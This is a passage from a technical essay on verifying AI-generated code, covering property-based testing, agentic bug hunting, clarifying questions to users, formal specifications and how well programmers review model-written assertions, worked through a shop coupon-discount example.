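McCarthy gives no figures for how many faults the scenarios catch or miss. StrongDM's *The Principles* says that the development loop runs until the withheld scenarios pass. If the agents learn anything from each failure, they are building partly to pass those scenarios, and the final pass is weaker evidence than a pass on scenarios used only once.

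Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* raises a different objection. The model that judges the software may have the same blind spots as the models that wrote it, and more varied scenarios can't fully remove that risk.

The wording of a scenario affects how much the judge has to decide. If the shop's scenario requires a member with a €105 order and a €10 coupon to pay the correct price, the judge has to work out that price and may accept €95.00. If the scenario gives the price as €85.50, the judge only has to compare two numbers.

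## Property-based testing

To write a test that expects €85.50 for the €105 order, somebody must first work out that price. Property-based testing checks a general rule instead, such as "adding a coupon never raises the price", so whoever writes the test doesn't need to know what any particular order should cost. A tool generates many orders and looks for one that breaks the rule.

### Properties, generators and counterexamples

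The method goes back to a tool for the programming language Haskell, which Claessen and Hughes (2000) presented in *QuickCheck*. A tester writes a property, which is a rule that should hold for every valid input, and a generator, which produces the inputs. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the claim under test as

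for every x: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

where f is the program, pre(x) means that x is a valid input, and P is the property, which can refer to both the input and the output. No tool can try every input, so it tries a sample. QuickCheck's default is 100.

A single input that breaks the property, called a counterexample, proves that either the program or the property is wrong. Claessen and Hughes illustrate this with the deliberately false claim that reversing two joined lists gives the same result as reversing each list and then joining them in the original order. QuickCheck refutes it with the lists [2] and [−2, 1]. Joining them and then reversing gives [1, −2, 2], while reversing each and then joining gives [2, 1, −2].

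Counterexamples from real programs can be long and confusing. Andy Gill, an early user of QuickCheck, extended it to search for a smaller input that still fails, a step now called shrinking. Hypothesis, a property-based testing tool for Python, does this automatically. In an example on its website, a test checks that x + y equals y + x. The test first fails on −10.0 and "nan", which means "not a number" and doesn't equal itself. Hypothesis then simplifies −10.0 to 0.0, which makes it clearer that "nan" is the cause.

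A passing test is only as informative as the property it checks and the generator that produces its inputs. Naziri and colleagues point out that a sorting function could lose items and still pass a test that only checks whether the output is in order. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into a sorted list, and it passed 100 cases, but in 43 of them the list was empty. When they tested a more complex algorithm, over 95% of the relevant cases were trivial, and they warn that such passes create "a false sense of security". They found errors in the properties they had written for that algorithm, but none in the algorithm itself.

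### The coupon property

In Hypothesis, the coupon property takes three lines:

```
@given(cart=st.floats(0, 200), coupon=st.floats(0, 20))
def test_coupon_never_raises_price(cart, coupon):
    assert price(cart, coupon, member=True) <= price(cart, 0, member=True)
```

The first line is the generator, and the last line compares two prices for the same cart. Naziri and colleagues call this kind of check metamorphic because it relates the results of two runs whose inputs differ in a known way. The check contains neither €95.00 nor €85.50.

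The agent's function breaks the property. A €105 cart costs €94.50 without a coupon but €95.00 with a €10 one. For a cart of x euros and a coupon of c euros, the price rises when three conditions hold:

- x > 100, so the member gets the discount without the coupon.
- x − c ≤ 100, so the coupon takes the discount away.
- c < 0.1x, so the coupon is worth less than the lost discount.

On a graph of carts against coupons, these conditions mark out a triangle with an area of about 55.6. If the generator draws carts uniformly from €0 to €200 and coupons from €0 to €20, the whole graph has an area of 4,000, so about 1.4% of inputs expose the error. The chance that at least one of 100 random orders does so is

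1 − (1 − 0.0139)^100 ≈ 75%

With 1,000 orders, the test is almost certain to find it. If the generator also chose at random whether the customer was a member, half the orders could never fail, and the chance with 100 orders would fall to about 50%. (Hypothesis doesn't draw numbers uniformly, so its actual chances would differ.)

The property still holds for some orders with a wrong price. The agent's reading and the shop's give different prices on 5% of these inputs, more than three times as many as break the property. With a €15 coupon, for instance, the agent's reading gives a price of €90 for the €105 cart instead of €81, but the property holds because €90 is still less than €94.50. These missed cases matter little because one counterexample is enough to make the test fail.

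Shrinking makes the counterexample easy to understand. The tool might first find a cart of €107.36 and a coupon of €8.91, then reduce them to a €101 cart and a €1 coupon. The coupon raises the price by €9.10, from €90.90 to €100, and a shop manager who has never read code can see that this is wrong.

However, the property doesn't test every part of the discount rule. It holds whether the 10% comes off before or after the coupon, so both €84.50 and €85.50 pass for the original order. It also doesn't test whether "over €100" includes exactly €100. Suppose the agent compares the right amount but writes `cart >= 100` where the shop means `cart > 100`. A €100 cart then costs €90 instead of €100, but coupons still only lower the price, so the property holds for every order the tool could generate.

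An ordinary test with a €100 cart would catch that mistake, if its writer knew what the shop wanted. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference between what properties and ordinary examples catch. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write both kinds of test for 16 small Python exercises whose published solutions contain bugs. Each kind caught 11 of the bugs, and together they caught 13. Properties did better on slow code and unexpected inputs, while examples did better on specific boundary values. The researchers had already removed tests with wrong expectations, so these results don't measure how often a model's properties are wrong.

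### Whether properties are easier to get right than code

*PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls errors shared by a model's code and its tests a "cycle of self-deception" and proposes property-based testing as a way out. It argues that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, a program needs an algorithm to break a number into prime factors, but a test can multiply the factors and compare the product with the original number.

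In a test on 100 programming-contest problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-32B, an open-weight model from early 2025, wrote a correct program for 63.0% of the problems. It wrote a valid property that distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones for 87.0%. On the 34 hardest problems, the figures were 32.4% for programs and 76.5% for properties.

Contest problems come with a few example inputs and outputs. When He and colleagues used these to discard any property that contradicted a known answer, verification accuracy rose to 93.0%. In a separate test of the method's components, replacing ordinary failure messages with unfiltered properties raised the share of problems solved by 1.3 percentage points, and filtering the properties added another 3.1 points.

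Much of the benefit therefore came from examples that somebody else supplied. The shop supplied none, and if the agent wrote its own, they would include €94.50 for the €105 cart without a coupon and €95.00 with one. The filter would then discard the coupon property because it contradicts those examples.

The 87.0% figure also comes from problems with precise statements. It shows that a model can often turn a clear statement into a check even when it can't solve the problem, but not that it would interpret an unclear one correctly. Even on contest problems, property checks missed many errors. In another experiment, 25.3% of programs gave wrong answers, and adding property checks exposed only about half of them.

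Haeri and Ghelichi tried property-based testing in their experiment with tickets and rules. A tester that had only the ticket generated random inputs and checked general properties. It caught 28 of the 30 faulty functions, nearly as many as the tests based on the full specification. Most of the faults involved missing checks on invalid input, and a tester can probably guess, without reading the rules, that invalid input should cause an error.

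It can also guess wrong. Of the 15 sets of properties, two rejected the correct reference implementation of a function that reads Roman numerals. Both required an error for "IIII", but the specification forbids only invalid characters, so the reference implementation accepts "IIII" as 4.

### Testing established software

A coding agent can look for properties in a program's code and documentation, write tests for them, run the tests and investigate the failures. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, instructed Claude Opus 4.1 to do this for 100 Python packages, and it produced 984 bug reports. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports sampled from the 80% that a model had scored highest. They judged 56% of these to be valid bugs and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting. Of the 21 reports with a perfect score under a stricter rubric, 18 were valid.

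One bug was in NumPy, a widely used numerical library. A function that samples from a distribution with no negative values sometimes returned negative numbers. To detect this, the agent only needed to know that no sample should be negative, not the correct value of any particular sample. The maintainers accepted a fix.

Other reports show how hard it is to infer intent from code. The `requests` library has a class, `LookupDict`, based on Python's built-in dictionary. The agent tested whether the class behaved like a dictionary and reported that it didn't, but a maintainer had explained years earlier that it wasn't supposed to. The agent also found that a function that calculates the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended and came from a difference between calendar systems, though they agreed that it was confusing.

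Naziri and colleagues tested the same method with Claude Opus 5 on ten programs, including the database PostgreSQL, the compiler GCC and the machine-learning library PyTorch. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated reports that others had filed independently after the model's training data ended. Of the remaining 136, maintainers had confirmed 65 and fixed 23 of those, rejected 3, and not yet decided on 68.

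Of the 180 reported bugs, 156 were wrong results rather than crashes or hangs, so fuzz tests like those in the Wisconsin study would have missed them. One was in cronie, which runs jobs on a schedule. In its day-of-week field, `*/2` means every second day starting on Sunday, but a cronie tool that lists upcoming runs included midnight on a Monday. The agent's test compared the tool's output with a 92-line model of the schedule format that the agent had written from the manual. Such a test is closer to a second implementation than to a simple property. If the same agent had also written the code, any misreading of the manual would appear in both the code and the test.

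The low rejection rate required a lot of filtering. In a separate run, only 9 of 30 distinct failures sampled from the agent's finished tests were real bugs. Before filing the 180 reports, the researchers had another agent discard false alarms, then read and reproduced each remaining bug themselves.

Naziri and colleagues estimate that documentation states the property behind 78% of these tests and code states it for 14%, so for most tests the agent didn't have to infer intent from code. People had written and used most of this documentation over many years. But if an agent has just written a discount function, it probably also wrote any documentation in the code, and a comment such as "applies 10% off if the total after coupons exceeds €100" would give a tester the wrong property.

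### Properties from requirements or from code

Shukla and colleagues compared the two sources on 25 web applications that Claude models had built from requirements documents. In one condition, an agent read the requirements and wrote down the properties they implied before it opened the code. It then used the code to find inputs that might break those properties, and could add new ones. In the other condition, an agent saw only the code and followed instructions adapted from Maaz and colleagues. Claude Opus 5 did the testing in both.

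A separate reviewer, also Opus 5, received the failing tests from both conditions without labels. It judged whether each test was valid and grouped tests that had found the same bug. This produced 169 candidate bugs, 70 of which both agents had found:

| | Requirements first | Code only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests written | 566 | 1,384 |
| Candidate bugs found | 126 | 113 |
| Found by this agent alone | 56 | 43 |
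| – unsafe handling of input | 9 | 21 |
| – wrong logic or calculation | 15 | 8 |
| – wrong, outdated or lost stored data | 19 | 5 |
| – problems with simultaneous or interrupted actions | 7 | 4 |
| – problems with access, identity or untrusted content | 6 | 5 |

The difference between 126 and 113 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). The agents differed more clearly in what they found. Under the requirements for a photo-sharing application, following a public account takes effect immediately. The requirements-first agent tested this rule on pairs of users with different histories and found that it failed when one user had asked to follow the other while the other's account was still private. After the account became public, a new attempt to follow it still returned "pending".

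In a code-hosting application, two people could save changes to the same branch at once and both get confirmation, but one change would then disappear from the history. The code-only agent had also tested simultaneous actions, but only in parts of the code described as handling them, which did not include the faulty part.

The code-only agent found problems that no requirements document would mention. In an events application, the registration form checked a username as typed, but the database stored some characters differently. A member whose username contained those characters could register but couldn't log in.

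A bug that both agents found shows why the source of a property also matters for the repair. A chat application checked whether one member could remove another in two places, first to decide whether to show the "kick" button and again to carry out the removal. When the two members had equal rank, the button check blocked the removal and the removal check allowed it. The code-only agent's test required only that the two checks agree, and its suggested fix would have changed the removal check, which was correct. The requirements allow removal at equal rank, so the other agent suggested correcting the button check.

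In a more tightly matched comparison, Shukla and colleagues had one agent finalize its list of properties from the requirements before seeing the code, and another write its list from the code alone. The code-only agent found more candidate bugs, 117 against 78, with 37 found by both. The requirements-first agent wrote more tests, 704 against 502, so using requirements probably doesn't explain why the requirements-based agent in the main experiment wrote so few. That agent's other instructions, which told it to look for a few consequential bugs, may be the reason.

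Some of the difference between the agents also comes from variation between runs. Shukla and colleagues ran each of the two main methods three times, which raised the pooled total to 270 candidate bugs. The code-only agent found more than the requirements-first agent in two of the three rounds. But the agents consistently found different kinds of bugs. Input handling accounted for 26–27% of the requirements-first agent's bugs in every run and 42–48% of the code-only agent's.

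A second benchmark, which uses human-written Python libraries with planted bugs, supports the view that the source of the properties matters. Both agents received detailed documentation of the libraries' functions, and they mostly found the same bugs. Of the 342 bugs that at least one agent found, both found 288.

### What the same model can't review

Opus 5 served as both tester and reviewer, so if the tester misread a requirement and wrote a property that correct code breaks, the reviewer might misread it the same way and count a bug that doesn't exist. To check for this, two of the researchers examined 25 candidate bugs without knowing which agent had found them. They judged all 25 to be genuine defects, although they were unsure whether four mattered in practice. With a sample this small, the false-positive rate could still be around 10%, but a much higher rate is unlikely.

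The check can't measure how many bugs the tests missed because of a shared misreading. Opus 5 had also built ten of the 25 applications. If it misread a requirement the same way when writing one of those applications and when writing the property, the test would pass. The reviewer saw only failing tests, and the two authors saw only bugs the reviewer had accepted, so none of them would have seen such a mistake.

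### Which properties repeat a misreading

Four possible properties of the shop's discount show what can happen. The corrected code compares `cart` with 100, as the shop intended, and otherwise matches the agent's function.

| Property | Agent's code | Corrected code | What the result reveals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A coupon never raises the price | Fails | Holds | The misread threshold |
| The price is never negative | Fails | Fails | A missing rule for coupons worth more than the order |
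| Members pay 10% less exactly when the total after the coupon exceeds €100 | Holds | Fails | Nothing, because the property contains the misreading |
| A larger order never costs less | Fails | Fails | Nothing, because the shop's rule doesn't have this property |

An agent that turned its own reading of the request into a rule would write the third property. A million random orders would all pass. Generating more inputs, like writing more tests, doesn't change s, the chance that the tests share the misreading. The agent would also have replaced a single wrong price with a rule that looks broad, and once somebody corrected the code, that rule would raise false alarms on far more orders.

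The coupon property avoids the misreading because it comes from the purpose of coupons, not from the ambiguous sentence about the threshold. An agent can know that coupons shouldn't raise prices and still misunderstand when the discount applies. The rule about negative prices avoids the misreading in the same way. About 5% of the generated orders would break that rule, so testing 100 orders would almost certainly expose the gap, though the shop would still have to choose a policy.

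An agent also has to keep a useful property after its test fails. Maaz and colleagues told their agent to test only properties explicitly stated in the code, and to check after each failure whether it had merely assumed the property. This prevents many false alarms, but nothing in the discount function states that a coupon can't raise the price, so an agent that followed these instructions strictly would discard the only property in the table that exposes the misreading.

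The fourth property, "a larger order never costs less", shows why agents need this kind of caution. It sounds as reasonable as the coupon rule, but under the shop's own policy a €100 order costs €100 and a €101 order costs €90.90. An agent that tested both properties would learn that a €1 coupon can add €9.10 to the price and that €1 of extra goods can take €9.10 off it. Only the coupon result is a mistake, but the agent couldn't tell that from the code alone.

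## Asking people to confirm the criteria

The shop's manager knows that a coupon shouldn't raise a price, even though the code contains no such rule. Lahiri argues that only the user can supply such knowledge. A tool can check a program against its specification, but not whether the specification matches what the user wants, because that exists only in the user's head. He therefore proposes that models turn requests into checkable statements and that people confirm the ones most likely to be wrong.

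These statements range from very small to complete. The smallest is a test, such as a price of €85.50 for the €105 order. A code contract is an assertion that runs inside the program, so it could check every price the shop charges. A logical contract is a claim about all possible orders, which a tool called a verifier tries to prove. The most complete is a specification in a specialized language, from which a compiler can generate the program. One system, 3DGen, has produced programs that read 20 standard network formats this way. According to Lahiri, even a few checks at the points where a request is likely to be ambiguous are worth the effort, and teams can add fuller specifications where they need more reliability.

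### Measuring a specification

Lahiri suggests judging a specification S by two properties: whether it accepts correct behavior and whether it rejects wrong behavior. A tool can estimate both from tests, before any program exists. Each test has an input i and a correct output o. S should accept every pair (i, o). The tool then changes o to various wrong outputs and counts the share that S rejects. (He calls the first property soundness and the second completeness, the reverse of how Barr and colleagues use the words.)

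For the €105 order with a €10 coupon, the correct output is €85.50. Two useful wrong ones are €95.00, the agent's price, and €84.50, which comes from taking off the 10% before the coupon:

| Specification | Accepts €85.50 | Rejects €95.00 | Rejects €84.50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The price is never negative | Yes | No | No |
| A coupon never raises the price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Members get 10% off if the total after the coupon exceeds €100 | No | No | Yes |
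| Members get 10% off the total after the coupon if the goods cost more than €100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second measure can reveal gaps in specifications that look complete. For example, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labeled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it, even if the lists have elements in common.

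Both measures depend on knowing the correct outputs. If the agent supplied €95.00 as the correct price, its own rule would get a perfect score and the shop's rule would fail. So someone who knows the policy still has to confirm a price, although one order is much easier to check than a whole specification.

### How TiCoder chooses a question

TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research and two universities, looks for the order most worth asking about. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe how it works:

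1. The user describes a function.
2. A model writes several candidate programs and a set of tests.
3. The system runs every test on every candidate.
4. It scores each test by dividing the smaller group of candidates, those that pass or those that fail, by the larger group. The test with the highest score goes to the user.
5. The user says whether the test is right, wrong or meaningless. In a second version of the system, a user who rejects a test also supplies the correct output.
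6. The system discards the candidates that contradict the answer, then asks another question or returns the remaining programs along with the approved tests.

Suppose three of five candidates apply the shop's threshold after the coupon and two apply it before. A test that expects €171 for a €200 cart with a €10 coupon scores 0, because all five pass. A test that expects €95.00 for the €105 order scores 2/3, because three pass and two fail. The manager sees the second test and rejects it, so the system discards the three programs that misread the rule. If the manager also supplies the correct total, €85.50, the system can discard any program that charges €84.50.

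Fakhoury and colleagues tested this with 15 programmers, nine of them from academia. For each of three short tasks, the programmers had to find the one correct program among five, using a different assistant each time. Their success rate was 40% when the assistant asked no questions. It rose to 84% when they first judged two tests as right or wrong, and they reported significantly less mental effort. When they had to supply the outputs themselves, the rate was 64%, which wasn't significantly better than without questions. Neither kind of question added significantly to the time taken.

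The researchers chose the tests in advance so that each would remove one or two programs. The study therefore doesn't show how often TiCoder finds a useful question, but it does show that a wrong answer can remove every correct program. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a list, starting from 0. Everyone who saw the answer 0 for [1, 2, 4, 6] accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer incorrectly wrote 3.

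In a larger benchmark, a reference implementation answered every question correctly in place of a user, so the results are an upper limit. The paper reports that the share of correct programs rose by an average of about 46 percentage points after up to five answers, although its figures for individual models average 33.5. The GPT-4 models gained 16 to 22 points. An earlier version, described in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), needed an average of 1.5 to 1.7 questions to find a test that matched the user's intent.

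### When every candidate agrees

If all five programs charge €95.00, every test the model writes scores 0. TiCoder might still happen to show the manager the €105 order, but the scores would not favor it. ClarifyGPT asks a question only when the programs' outputs differ, so it would not ask one here.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, measured how often this happens. In a simulation, GPT-4.1-mini wrote ten programs for each request. If they behaved differently, it asked a question, and a second model that knew the intended program answered. On ambiguous versions of 378 MBPP exercises, this raised the success rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, still far below the 75.8% for the original descriptions. For 23% of the exercises, all ten programs had the same wrong behavior, so the user received a wrong program without any question. The share ranged from 11%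 to 49.7% across the five sets of unclear requests. (Some of these failures came from difficult problems rather than misreadings.)

Writing more programs helps, but slowly. If a model chooses the correct reading with probability ε, the chance that k independent programs all miss it is

(1 − ε)^k

When ε is 1%, ten programs have only a 9.6% chance of including the correct reading, and it takes 299 programs to raise that chance to 95%. Richter and Papadakis estimate that generating about 300 programs for each of the 378 exercises with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost more than $391 in total.

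In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026), a model lists the points that a request leaves open, without waiting for a disagreement. For each point, it writes two throwaway programs that resolve it differently, then looks for an input that gives different results. In the discount example, the two programs would give the same price for the €200 cart but different prices for the €105 cart, €85.50 and €95.00. The manager would see those two prices and choose one. The system keeps that choice as a "decision pin", which is both an instruction to the coding model and a test of its program.

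On 40 small tasks, each with one planted ambiguity, two models produced a pin that captured the intended decision 85% and 90% of the time. Ordinary tests were much less reliable, since 42.7% of the 600 test suites that models wrote from the same requests had no test that distinguished the two readings. Models that reviewed the request alongside the finished tests and code named the planted ambiguity in only 4 of 30 reviews, compared with 30 of 30 when they looked for ambiguities in the request itself.

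However, those reviews of the request listed a median of seven points, so a person could face many unimportant questions. Mitsui didn't test the method with people or compare it with TiCoder. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the two models tested, also drafted the tasks. A pin also settles only the case in its example, so a price of €85.50 for the €105 order doesn't show whether an order of exactly €100 gets the discount.

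### What a formal proof adds

A proof covers every input that satisfies its assumptions. The 100 random orders in the property-based test had about a 25% chance of missing the coupon error. A sound verifier could never prove that a coupon doesn't raise the price, because in the agent's function it sometimes does.

But the agent could ask the verifier to prove instead that, for every order, members get 10% off exactly when the total after the coupon exceeds €100. The function does this, so the proof would be correct, but the shop would still overcharge the customer. In Sion and April's terms, a proof can show that the program (P) meets the specification (S), but not that S matches what the person requires (R). The proof also assumes that `cart` excludes delivery.

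Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested whether models write the right claim when the program is wrong. They gave three models 903 faulty C programs by human contestants, together with the problem statements, and asked for formal specifications. A faithful specification should make verification fail. The table shows how many programs received one, and how many passed verification because the specification copied the fault or was too weak to exclude it:

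| Model | Faithful specification | Passed: fault copied | Passed: too weak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 235 (26.0%) | 27 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 222 (24.6%) | 48 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 219 (24.3%) | 36 | 33 |

The remaining specifications had invalid syntax, contradicted the problem statement or could not be classified. The researchers sorted them by running tests, and the results agreed only moderately with human judgments. They had also turned off the models' reasoning modes, so the models could probably do better.

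Of the faulty programs, 6.8% passed verification, compared with 18.5% of the correct ones. If one program in five were faulty, a pass would lower the chance of a fault from 20% to 8.5%, or to 3.5% with GPT-5.5. A pass is therefore useful evidence, but even GPT-5.5's specifications led to a proof for only about a quarter of the correct programs. Leaving out the problem statement raised the share of correct programs that passed from 18.5% to 22.7%, because specifications that follow the code are easier to prove. A developer who measures success by the number of completed proofs would encourage models to copy the code, including its faults.

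People also make mistakes in formal specifications. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small problems with human-written specifications in the proof language Lean. They found 80 flawed specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. The agents had still proved programs correct against 24 to 34 of the flawed specifications.

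In 15 cases, the specification joined two conditions with "and" where it needed "if … then". In the shop example, the same mistake would be to require that every customer who spends over €100 "is a member and gets 10% off". No program can satisfy that, because some customers aren't members. CLEVER accepts a model's specification if the model can prove it equivalent to the human-written one, meaning that exactly the same programs satisfy both. If no program satisfies either, the two are trivially equivalent, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed two proofs of this kind.

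Models can also write good specifications for problems of this size. Over up to three runs, Claude wrote at least one defensible specification for 159 of the 161 problems, although Claude made most of the judgments about what was defensible and the researchers then inspected them. For 13 problems, the description allowed a second reasonable reading that differed from the human-written specification. A proof can't settle that kind of disagreement, or the one in the shop example.

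### How well people review criteria

Confirmation is useful only if people notice when a criterion is wrong. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions with model-written assertions about the functions' results. The programmers had to decide whether each assertion was correct, and could assume that the function was.

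The programmers recognized 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing. Their confidence was around 4 out of 5 in both cases. They spent an average of 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted an assertion and 123 seconds when they caught the error. More experienced programmers did no better.

One function returns the sorted elements that two lists share, without repeats. An incorrect assertion for this function kept repeated elements from the first list, so for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it rejected the correct result, [1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw the assertion noticed the error.

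Explanations in plain English didn't improve accuracy overall. People were less accurate with explanations that omitted one of the assertion's conditions than with exact explanations, and more confident than with no explanation. An agent that summarizes its criteria for a busy manager could easily leave out such a condition.

Suppose the agent misreads 200 of the 1,000 requests in the earlier example, and its tests always share the misreading. A reviewer with the accuracy measured in the study would approve the criteria for 102 of the misread requests and 591 of the correctly read ones. Misreadings would make up 14.7% of the approved requests, compared with 20% of all requests. The reviewer would also reject correct criteria for 209 requests.

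These figures probably underestimate what the manager could do with the €105 order. The assertions were general rules in code, written by older models, and participants had to work out what each function should do. The manager already knows the policy and only has to recognize a price. In the TiCoder study, everyone who saw a wrong expected output for one of the tasks rejected it, though only about five people did that task with that assistant. No experiment has directly compared asking people about general rules with asking them about specific examples. A list of general properties is shorter than a list of individual prices, but the assertion study suggests that people should see examples with the properties.

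### Time, attention and later wishes

Participants in the assertion study averaged 133.5 seconds per item, including rating time. At that speed, the 27 criteria in one of Anthropic's sprint contracts would take an hour to review, and the 1,221 tests for `less` would take 45 hours. Single prices are quicker to check, but Kaufman and Murali limited their survey to ten items because pilot participants began to lose attention after that. They also excluded answers that took less than 20 seconds, whereas outside an experiment nobody removes the approvals of people who didn't read the criteria.

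People discover some of what they want only when they see the product, as Cursor's team did with the speed of its browser. The shop's manager could correctly confirm €85.50 and later notice on the checkout page that a €100 order costs more than a €101 order. If the manager then changes the policy, the original answer was still correct when given, and more careful questions about coupons wouldn't have revealed the change. The manager needs to look at working versions as well as confirm tests.

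### Recording open questions before coding

A team can save people's time by sending them only the questions that nobody else can answer. In *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, Nakul Pandey describes how a team at Salesforce does this. Before coding starts, the team requires a specification that lists the required behavior, measures of success, assumptions, unresolved questions and failure conditions.

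In the first version of this workflow, agents sent nearly every question to an engineer, including which command ran the tests. Agents now look up answers that are in the existing code or documents and must cite evidence for them, while people answer the questions that require a decision. This division fits the *SWE-RPG* results, where most of the points missing from requests were technical details.

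Pandey gives the example of a control that lets users disconnect a property from its data source. The agents found how the existing code stored such connections, but they couldn't determine whether disconnecting should clear the whole value or keep any fixed text in it. The team chose to clear everything. That contradicted an assumption elsewhere in the draft specification, so the workflow changed the success criteria and tests before the agents wrote the code.

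*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) examines what four experienced developers, all early adopters of coding agents, had published about their work. All four settled the purpose, constraints and success criteria before they delegated anything, and agents could draft specifications but had no authority to make decisions.

Salesforce is describing its own workflow, and its account covers only two pieces of work. The first needed one human decision and the second needed none. Pandey reports more than 4,500 passing tests for the first, but doesn't say how many misreadings, if any, got through or compare the workflow with another process. The workflow also relies on an agent to notice that there is a question to ask. If the agent found only one meaning in the shop's sentence about coupons, it would have nothing to record, and the manager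 would never see the €105 order.
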